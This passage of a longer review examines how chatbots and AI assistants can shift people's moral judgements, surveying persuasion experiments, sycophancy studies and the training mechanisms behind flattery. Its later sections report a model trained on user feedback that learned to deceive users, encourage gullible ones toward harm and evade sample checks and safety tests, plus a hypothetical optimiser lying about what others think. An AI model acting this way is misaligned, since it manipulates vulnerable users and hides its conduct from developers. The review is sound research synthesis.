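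The part about personal connection is persuasive because it explains why attitudes to gay people changed faster than attitudes to race. The part about the belief that people are born gay is less certain, since people who already accept gay people may adopt that belief to justify themselves. Kumar and colleagues think the belief may be partly false, because culture as well as biology may influence sexuality. They would prefer people to accept gay relationships because adults should be free to love whom they like. An honest adviser that corrected every factual mistake might therefore weaken some people's tolerance, so a system optimising only for the result might leave this mistake uncorrected.

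### What people think everyone else thinks

Laws and court rulings can change people's idea of what others believe more quickly than they change people's own opinions. *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a two-part study of this by Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, conducted around the Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States. Before the ruling, the researchers showed people an invented expert opinion that the court was either very likely or very unlikely to allow same-sex marriage. Those who thought it likely became more supportive and thought other Americans were more supportive too.

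The Supreme Court's actual 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage had a narrower effect. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a Behavioral Scientist article by Paluck's research group, reports that the team surveyed the same 1,063 people repeatedly from March to late July 2015. Participants' own views did not shift, but immediately after the ruling, both liberals and conservatives thought that many more Americans supported same-sex marriage than they had thought before.

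The group later tracked about 3,000 people's views on abortion. In May 2022 someone leaked a draft of the Supreme Court ruling that would end the constitutional right to abortion. People's own views again did not change, but their estimate of public support for legal abortion rose, even though the court was moving against it. The researchers suspect that people were responding more to the public's reaction, which was celebration in 2015 and protest in 2022, than to the court.

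Four weeks after a ruling is too soon to exclude slower effects, and other studies do find that laws change attitudes. Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert interviewed the same Iowans before and after their state's highest court legalised same-sex marriage, and found that some changed their minds in response. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a larger study by Eugene Ofosu and colleagues, in which anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that passed legalisation locally. In states where the Supreme Court imposed legalisation, bias rose afterwards. People seem to respond differently to a change made in their own state than to one imposed from outside.

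An AI system that optimises for wellbeing may target people's beliefs about what others think, because these are easy to change. Suppose ninety people disapprove of ten others and are hostile to them. If each of the ninety came to think that the rest had stopped minding the ten, most would probably keep quiet about their disapproval, and the hostility would fade. But the system wouldn't have changed anyone's moral values, and it might have had to lie about what the others thought.

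### Signs of a reversal

Kumar and colleagues expected acceptance to keep growing, though they warned of a backlash. Acceptance has since declined. *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then slipped to 65% by May 2026. The share of Americans who consider gay relationships morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 62%, which Gallup describes as the lowest since 2016.

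Most of the fall in support for marriage equality happened among Republicans. *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026) puts their support at 22% in 2004 and 37% in 2026. Gallup had earlier reported 55% in 2021 and 2022, so support rose by about 2 points a year and then fell by 4 or 5 points a year. Some supporters may have left the party, which would lower its figure, but switching parties doesn't change national support, which also fell. If three in ten adults are Republicans, their 18-point fall accounts for about 5 of the 6 points lost nationally.

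This happened far too quickly for cohort replacement to explain it. Many Republicans may have shifted only while leaders and public opinion seemed to be shifting, then returned to their baseline, as the theory of settled dispositions would predict. Or they may never have changed their minds, and became readier to tell pollsters what they thought once disapproval seemed respectable again. Polls that survey different people each year can't show which explanation is right.

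Other polls also show that acceptance has stopped rising, but they differ on how far it has fallen. Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US* reports that the Public Religion Research Institute found 65% support this year, down from 69% in 2022. A YouGov poll in July found 54%, but YouGov's recent figures have been consistently lower than other pollsters', and 13% of respondents in the July poll weren't sure.

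Researchers also use tests of implicit bias, which measure how quickly people associate a group with good or bad words. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (Charlesworth and Banaji, 2022) analysed 7.1 million tests of implicit and openly stated attitudes that Americans took on a website between 2007 and 2020. Implicit anti-gay bias fell by 64%. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024* adds 2.5 million people and finds that bias has since risen. Attitudes to sexuality, transgender people, race and skin tone worsened most, by 6–13% on the implicit tests and by 10–108% on direct questions.

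These percentages are measured from a low base. If implicit anti-gay bias stood at 100 in 2007 and fell to 36, a rise of 13% would bring it only to about 41. UnHerd's *Does the popularity of Heated Rivalry reveal acceptance or mask rising homophobia?* (2026) accuses researchers of overselling the reversal, and this arithmetic gives the criticism some support. The test-takers are also volunteers, and the mix of people who volunteer may have changed.

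The views of young people could matter more in the long run. Cox, Grace and Shields (2026) write in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?* that young men have become notably less supportive, and they reject the usual explanations that these men have become more religious or more conservative. If the trend continues, cohort replacement will do less to spread acceptance than it has so far.

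The reversal may also be mainly American. *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (University of Illinois, 2025) reports falling bias across much of the world, although the research covers a longer period and might not show a recent reversal.

### How far, how fast and which way

American support for same-sex marriage rose by an average of about 1.7 percentage points a year, among the fastest moral shifts that pollsters have recorded. A single conversation or class can change people's views for months, but the change is usually small and occurs only in some people. Larger changes seem to take years of experience with particular people, or a new generation. On this evidence, persuading most adults by any single method would take an optimiser a lot of time and effort, while children would be much easier to influence.

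Researchers have almost always tested one influence at a time. Broockman and Kalla's canvassers visited once, and Schwitzgebel's students had one class on the ethics of eating meat. No study has followed people whose adviser talked to them every day for ten years while also helping to choose their friends, their news and their children's lessons. The modest effects of brief experiments are weak evidence of what an AI system in that role could do.

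The same mechanisms can make people's moral views kinder or crueller. People conform to cruel groups as well as to kind ones. Contact with another group can go badly, and Fiona Barlow and colleagues found in 2012 that bad experiences with members of another race predicted prejudice more strongly than good experiences predicted its absence. Stories about a crime can reduce sympathy as effectively as stories about exclusion increase it. There is a better case that argument favours kindness, because it is hard to defend treating one's own daughter differently from a stranger's. But a father could also become consistent by turning against his daughter, and some fathers do.

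Some moral views have become stricter. As Americans came to accept gay relationships, they grew more disapproving of adultery. In the General Social Survey, the share calling it always wrong rose from about 70% in the early 1970s to about 80% by the 2000s. Both changes fit the idea that people increasingly judge sexual behaviour by whom it hurts. If that is right, moral views have moved in a consistent direction in recent decades, but this depends on people noticing who gets hurt, and the Republican figures suggest that a large group can reverse course quickly.

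## Experiments in which chatbots changed moral judgements

In the past few years, researchers have run experiments that use a chatbot in place of a canvasser or teacher. Two teams studied changes in moral judgements and checked two weeks later whether the changes had lasted. Others studied prejudice, factual beliefs and political opinions, usually with far more participants.

### Duties or total welfare

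In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that certain moral rules and duties hold whatever the consequences. The other argued from utilitarianism, favouring whatever would do most for total welfare.

In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of the bots. Each person discussed every dilemma with the bot, usually for two or three exchanges, before judging that dilemma again. Two weeks after that, everyone judged all 20 again without a bot.

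Someone who approves of harming one person to help several may care a great deal about the people saved, or may simply not be bothered by harm, so approval rates alone reveal little about people's values. To distinguish these motives, Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, which the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, the benefit outweighs the harm, so duty and welfare conflict. In the other ten, a similar harm brings too little benefit to justify it, so duty and welfare both count against it. In an invented pair, someone might break a man's arm to get the key to a room where a child is suffocating, or to a room where somebody has left an umbrella.

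The method assumes that welfare determines a person's answer with probability *U*. When it does not, duty determines the answer with probability *D*. When neither does, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

share of pointless harms rejected = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

share of useful harms rejected = (1 − *U*) × *D*

*U* is the share of pointless harms a person rejects minus the share of useful harms they reject. Dividing the share of useful harms rejected by 1 − *U* gives *D*. Suppose Anna and Ben each reject two of the ten useful harms. Anna also rejects nine of the ten pointless ones, so her *U* is 0.7 and her *D* is about 0.67. Ben rejects only five, so his *U* is 0.3 and his *D* is about 0.29. Counting only the useful harms they reject would make them look equally utilitarian, but Ben accepts useful harms mostly because he minds harm less.

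The table gives each group's average standardised score, where 0 is the average across all participants and sessions and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Leaning | Bot | Before | Right after discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Duty-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty | Welfare-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Welfare | Duty-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Welfare | Welfare-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

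Each bot strengthened people's leaning towards the view it argued for and had little effect on their leaning towards the other view. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on duty and 0.98 on welfare. A gap of 0.90 means a typical person who had talked to the duty-based bot scored higher on duty than about 82% of those who had talked to the welfare-based bot. Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 on duty and 0.73 on welfare.

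The random assignment shows that the two bots led people to different judgements, but because everyone in this study talked to a bot, it doesn't show how much either bot changed those judgements. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the changes, because the groups started at similar levels and a different leaning grew stronger in each.

A second study, of 274 Americans, included a group that judged the dilemmas without a bot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the duty-based bot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on duty and 0.75 lower on welfare, while those who talked to the welfare-based bot scored 0.67 higher on welfare. The study had no follow-up. Because the comparison group had no conversation, the study also can't show whether a chatbot does more than a leaflet containing the same arguments would.

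### An optimiser that explains itself

The welfare-based bot is the closest thing in these experiments to a wellbeing optimiser. It gave the kind of reasons an optimiser would give if it explained its decisions honestly, though it didn't calculate anyone's wellbeing. People who discussed 20 dilemmas with it came to give more weight to total welfare. An optimiser might therefore spread its way of judging right and wrong just by answering questions about its decisions.

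Neither the optimists nor the pessimists predicted this effect. It could also weaken the safeguard Alerus relied on, because people who accept harm whenever it raises total wellbeing would be outraged less often by a system that causes harm for that reason.

People who judge the same way as an optimiser may still disagree with it about particular decisions. In the second study, Lyu and colleagues asked participants to imagine that their local government was considering 11 new policies, and to rate each from 1 to 7. The policies included freedom of choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, and the use of torture to interrogate terrorists. The researchers then estimated the bots' indirect effects on policy views by measuring how far a bot had shifted a moral leaning, estimating how strongly that leaning was associated with views on each policy, and multiplying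 the two.

The welfare-based bot had no significant indirect effect on views of any policy through the welfare leaning. Lyu and colleagues had expected this, because people who agree that consequences matter can still disagree about what the consequences will be. In the invented town, a resident who had learned to add up everyone's wellbeing might defend the ten or favour suppression, depending on whether she counted the disapproval of the ninety.

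The duty-based bot indirectly lowered agreement with ten of the 11 policies, by between 0.22 and 0.52 points, and lowered willingness to vote for all of them. Agreement fell most for abortion, followed by compulsory vaccination. The researchers suggest that people who focus on duty would rather leave things as they are than share responsibility for a possible wrong.

That is plausible, but the researchers randomised only which bot people talked to, not how strongly they leaned towards duty. The link between that leaning and support for the policies is a correlation. Some people may be more inclined than others to answer no, which would raise their duty score and lower their support for every policy on the list. A bot could also have an indirect effect without changing support for a policy overall, because it may influence people in other ways that cancel that effect out.

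### Stricter and more lenient

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. The participants read eight descriptions of fairly minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated how immoral each one was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely).

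After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the cases, the bot discussed what had happened and secretly tried to change the person's rating. For the other four, a different bot chatted about a neutral subject such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each case again straight after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the cases once more about two weeks later.

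The persuasive bot always argued against the person's first rating, whereas everyday chatbots more often flatter their users. If the rating was above 5, the bot argued for leniency, for example by citing the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure they were under. If it was below 5, the bot argued for strictness, for example by citing foreseeable harm. If it was exactly 5, the bot argued for leniency or strictness at random.

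| Conversation | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later | Reported effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 1.58, then 2.27 |
| Bot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | 0.83, then 1.05 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 | No significant change |

People's ratings moved by between half a point and a point and a half, which is less dramatic than the effect sizes may suggest, since psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The effect sizes also depend on how researchers calculate them. If we divide each change by the average spread of the two sets of ratings being compared, the effect of arguing for strictness is about 0.95 on both occasions, and the effect of arguing for leniency is about 0.6 and then 0.7. Teng and colleagues found no significant difference between the second and third ratings, although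 they describe the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks.

The experiment shows that a chatbot can shift the same people's moral judgements in opposite directions. Within an hour, the 26 people who encountered both kinds of argument became, on average, stricter about some cases and more lenient about others. With different instructions, the same kind of bot could argue for accepting the ten or for converting them.

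### Drift towards the middle

People rarely give the same rating twice. Someone who usually rates the teacher's behaviour at 6 may give it an 8 on a bad day, and will probably be closer to 6 the next time. Extreme ratings therefore tend to move towards the middle of the scale without any persuasion, an effect called regression to the mean. Teng's bot almost always pushed ratings in the same direction.

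The researchers' main measure of persuasion makes the problem worse. For the cases the bot argued about, they counted movement in the bot's direction as positive, so drift looked like persuasion. For the cases followed by neutral chat, they counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative, so drift from the two ends of the scale partly cancelled out.

Teng and colleagues address regression to the mean in their supplement. They split the neutral-chat cases by whether people's first rating was above or below 5, and compare each group with the persuasion cases that started on the same side. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had moved significantly only in the persuasion cases. This is good evidence that the immediate effect is real.

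Their reply is less convincing about the following two weeks. During that time, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean, while the ratings the bot had lowered stayed about the same. They conclude that the persuasion lasted, but this pattern means the gap between the two conditions was narrowing. The researchers compare the first rating with the second, and the second with the third. To show how much of the effect survived, they would also need to compare the total change from first to third rating in the two conditions.

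The shift towards strictness is harder to explain by drift, because ratings rose by about a point and a half, but that result came from fewer people. Low ratings in the neutral condition also rose somewhat by the follow-up, and the difference between the conditions over those two weeks was not significant.

Two other results count against a deep change in values. People who became more lenient about a wrong did not want a significantly lighter punishment for it. Teng and colleagues point out that the bot was meant to change only the immorality ratings, but someone who really thought less badly of the teacher might be expected to want a lighter punishment for him. Participants also found the two bots about equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, though asking them directly would have been a better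 test.

### Remembering an answer

Both follow-ups reused the dilemmas people had already discussed. Suppose a woman talks to a bot about the manager who promoted his relative and decides that his behaviour was understandable. When she reads the same dilemma two weeks later, she may remember her decision and repeat it, even if her standards for managers have not changed.

Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this kind of memory, and people probably forget some of their answers to 20 dilemmas. But discussing a dilemma makes it easier to remember. A better test would include new dilemmas that no bot had mentioned. If people's values had changed, their judgements of those dilemmas should change too. The policy questions come closest to this, but participants answered them in the same session as the conversations.

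Teng and colleagues note that in research on conformity, the effect of other people's opinions fades within about three days, and they suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer. But the conformity research measured the effect of seeing a number, while Teng and colleagues' participants had five minutes of argument. A fairer comparison would be with the philosophy students who discussed eating meat, whose later purchases gave some evidence that they were acting on their new views.

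*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 130 people in Japan judged two versions of the trolley problem and then received ChatGPT's arguments against their answers. Afterwards, 32% reversed their judgement on whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of five, and 37% reversed their judgement on whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

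These figures probably overstate the effect of the arguments. Everyone received a counterargument, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answer without one. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people departed from their usual answers up to 20% of the time when nobody was arguing with them. The six-point scale also had no midpoint, so moving from 3 to 4 counted as a reversal.

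People who were less confident in their first judgement changed it more easily, as did older people with lower cognitive scores in the footbridge case. General trust in AI did not predict who would reverse their judgement. An optimiser that targeted the people easiest to persuade might therefore start with those who are unsure of themselves or find it hard to weigh an argument, and a general distrust of AI would not necessarily protect them.

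### Chatbots and prejudice

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tested something closer to the optimists' prediction about tolerance. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o for about six exchanges or to have no conversation. They modelled the conversations on deep canvassing but also had the bot tailor its arguments to each person's answers to a questionnaire about moral values. For example, it might cite medical associations to someone who valued authority, and religious teaching about human dignity to someone who valued purity.

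Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to the bot felt about 4 points warmer towards transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100, after adjustment for their earlier feelings. A week later the adjusted difference was less than 2 points and no longer statistically significant. The canvassers in Miami had increased warmth by about 10 points, and the increase lasted at least three months, although later canvassing experiments found smaller effects.

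Willingness to show support through actions such as signing a petition rose by about 0.23 standard deviations, but a week later the adjusted estimate was only about 0.05. Agreement with statements about equal rights rose by about 0.09, and the estimate was much the same a week later. That later estimate was no longer statistically significant, mainly because more than half of the participants had dropped out, which made every estimate less precise, so the study doesn't establish that the effect on agreement disappeared.

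People also dropped out during the first session: 12.2% of the group that talked to the bot and 1.5% of the other group. If the conversation annoyed people with negative views into leaving, the remaining group would look more tolerant than it should. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for this in several ways and found similar immediate effects.

The bot's instructions let it use simulated personal stories. In the published example conversation, it referred to "those of us who believe in compassion and fairness". A canvasser who invented a transgender cousin would be deceiving voters, and an AI system that did the same could be promoting tolerance by manipulation.

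*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested contact instead of argument. People who talked to a bot that played a supporter of the other political party afterwards felt warmer towards the other side than people who had talked to a bot about cats and dogs. An AI model rated the cats-and-dogs bot's conversations as slightly more empathetic and about as friendly. The biggest difference was that the bot playing the opponent contradicted people's stereotypes.

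This suggests that friendly conversation alone was not what changed people's feelings. But the supporter they met did not exist. If a bot plays an opponent who is more reasonable than most real ones, people may become more tolerant because they have been misled, and meeting real opponents could undo the effect. An optimiser in the town could also use this method, introducing the ninety to invented members of the ten who were unusually easy to like.

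### Persuading anyone of anything

These experiments bear on a disagreement in the discussion under *Is friendly AI trivial if the AI cannot rewire human values*. Alerus doubted that intelligence brings the power to persuade anyone of anything, while one critic thought an AI could convince people of pretty much anything.

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted for two months. Many researchers had thought that such beliefs hardly responded to evidence, and the result gave sceptics like Alerus some reason to reconsider. Costello and another group of colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. These are factual beliefs, though, and people can change them without changing their moral views.

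*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

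Randomly chosen members of the public moved people's ratings by 4.7 points more than the unrelated chat did. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13. The researchers let the debaters choose the policies, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They later let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' effect then rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. None of the 275 people who competed against the AI in these first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

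The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. It replied almost immediately with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed people's minds more. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information.

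On this evidence, Alerus was right to doubt that an AI could persuade any person of any view. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups, so about half of the opponents still did not support it. But the critic was right that an AI could out-argue people by ordinary means. A ban on rewiring brains would not remove the AI's advantage of sending long messages quickly, because people also send long messages, only more slowly. Designers who wanted to limit this advantage would have to restrict how much the system could say as well as what methods it could use.

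Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 rated the policies they had discussed five to ten months earlier. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, people were asked to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

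These results make the two-week follow-ups in the moral experiments look short. In Lyu's first study, people kept roughly 70–80% of the shift after two weeks, but much of that could still disappear within a year. However, Hackenburg's participants were discussing policies, and changes in moral convictions might fade more slowly or be harder to produce.

Fading also changes the calculation for the town. Persuading the ninety looked so attractive over ten years because the system had to do it only once. If it had to persuade them again every year, each round would be worthwhile only if it lowered wellbeing by less than about 0.56 units per person, instead of about 5.6. Yearly persuasion could still meet that limit, because an AI can repeat a conversation for very little money and people may not mind having it. In the donation experiment, participants enjoyed talking to the AI more than talking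 to the canvassers.

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part. A system that had to find willing listeners would have a harder time, but a trusted adviser wouldn't, because people would come to it. Telling people they were talking to an AI might not protect them much, since the researchers cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive.

Nobody yet knows what happens when the conversations continue for years. If each one left a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, ten conversations would move someone by 19 points. Later conversations might have less effect because the person would already have heard the best arguments, or they might keep earlier shifts from fading.

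## What today's assistants do to their users' moral views

Unlike the bots in those experiments, ordinary assistants have no instructions to change people's minds, and nobody trains them to maximise wellbeing either. Much of their training rewards replies that people approve of. Typically, paid raters compare pairs of replies, and developers use the comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how much people will like a reply. The assistant then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Developers reward other qualities too, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness and safety.

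Approval differs from wellbeing in when it is measured and whom it covers. Suppose a woman falls out with her sister over their mother's care and asks an assistant whether she behaved badly. If it tells her she was right, she will probably be pleased and may press the thumbs-up button. The sisters might then not speak for five years, but her rating would not reflect that or the effect on her sister. A system optimising for wellbeing would count the effects on both women over all five years, so it might well suggest an apology.

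It is also easier to win approval by agreeing with people than by changing their minds. A system that plans far ahead can gain from converting the baker who won't trade on Sundays, but one trained to win approval for its next reply can tell both him and his rival who opens on Sundays that they are right. We should therefore expect training on approval to leave people's moral views roughly unchanged but make people more certain of them, which neither the optimists nor the pessimists had considered.

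### Telling people they were right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, on three sets of messages. The first was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The second was 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The models endorsed what people had done or planned to do much more often than human respondents, who endorsed it 39% of the time. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed these acts 47% of the time.

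That last figure is less alarming than it seems because it covers only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave 1,432 of those, so it openly endorsed about 10% of all the statements and took no explicit side on most of the rest. The models are also fairly old, and include GPT-4o and members of Meta's Llama 3 family. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of models to the next, though it hasn't disappeared.

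Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or critical bot over eight turns. The table shows how people who got the flattering version differed from those who got the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

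| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had opinions about what had happened. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply had a significant effect on these judgements.

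The experiments had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them humbler. The researchers looked at neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. Flattery may work by leaving out the other person's point of view. In an exploratory analysis, flattering replies were less likely to mention it, so readers had less reason to think about it.

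A person can judge one case in their own favour without changing their moral values. A woman who decides she owes her sister no apology can still believe that people should apologise when they are in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues also didn't check whether participants still held their judgments a month later. But if an assistant sided with the woman in every quarrel for ten years, she might come to expect much less of herself than of other people. She might still sincerely describe her values as she always had, in which case a questionnaire about moral principles would miss the change.

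Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality, and in two of the experiments they were about 13% more willing to return to the same adviser. Many described the flattering models as fair or objective. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, people who saw their adviser as objective were more strongly affected.

### Asking Claude for a verdict

Young people seem particularly likely to ask chatbots about their quarrels. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers had talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* cites a lower figure from the Pew Research Center, which found that 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional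 support or guidance. These surveys asked about different things, and none of them covered moral questions separately.

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They count a value judgement as distorted if it isn't authentic to the person's own values. A transcript rarely reveals what those values are, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion, meaning how far users handed their moral judgement over to Claude. They graded it on three levels above "none", for which Anthropic's summary gives approximate rates:

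- Mild, in 1 in 70 conversations: the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a question of values but stays in charge.
- Moderate, in 1 in 210: the user regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking it to say whether they are a good person.
- Severe, in 1 in 2,100: the user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

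Together these make up about 2% of conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 48,000 of them would be severe cases.

The moderate and severe cases mostly involved Claude judging people after hearing only one side. For instance, it called partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave them. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely argued with them. Because users sought the verdicts, these cases are quite different from the pessimists' picture of a system that influences people against their will.

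The scale measures deference, which isn't the same as distortion. A woman who defers to her rabbi on every moral question would also score highly, and that deference may be one of her most firmly held values. The researchers accept that deference can be harmless. Their classifier was a version of Claude. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

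The researchers found no case in the main sample where a user's value judgement had become distorted. But they could detect one only if the user noticed and said so in the same conversation. A man who slowly adopted Claude's view of his marriage probably wouldn't notice, and if he did, he would more likely tell his wife than tell Claude.

They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The few in which a user's values or actions did seem to have become distorted got a lower share, but this is weak evidence of how people feel later, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025.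 The researchers can't say why, but users may have changed how they use Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

### What approval teaches a model

If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings might learn to flatter only those who fall for it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other AI models simulated the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

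Within a few rounds, the model learned to do whatever pleased its simulated users. It told them their tickets were booked when the booking system had failed, and it agreed with their political views, however extreme. It also encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal if they rewarded encouragement.

In one version, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these hints, encouraged those users to do harmful things and gave everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed this behaviour, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual.

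Neither of two remedies fully worked. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could have falsely reassured a developer. Using another AI to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

These users were simulated, and real gullible people aren't labelled as such. The researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. The study shows what this kind of training can teach a model, but not how often that happens outside the laboratory.

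In a milder case, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

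Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, have since worked out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They look at users who hold a false belief, and ask how often the model agrees with it. If every reply that agrees earns one score from the reward model and every reply that corrects the user earns another, their result reduces to

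new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(*β* × *d*)

where *d* is how much higher the agreeing replies score, *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and exp(*x*) is about 2.718 to the power of *x*. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief one time in five, which is odds of 0.25. If *β* × *d* is 1, training raises the rate to 40%. If it is 2, the rate reaches 65%. A model that never agreed to begin with stays at zero however biased the raters are, because training only makes existing tendencies more or less common.

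Hard training can also amplify rare replies when scores vary among agreeing replies and among corrections. Even if corrections score higher on average, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can make the model more sycophantic. In computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement.

One proposal is to penalise agreement just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before. This is sensible for beliefs about medicine or arithmetic, but it is harder to apply to moral views, because someone has to decide which views count as false. In the invented town, the assistant would be penalised for agreeing with the ninety people's disapproval of the ten only if the developer had listed that disapproval as false.

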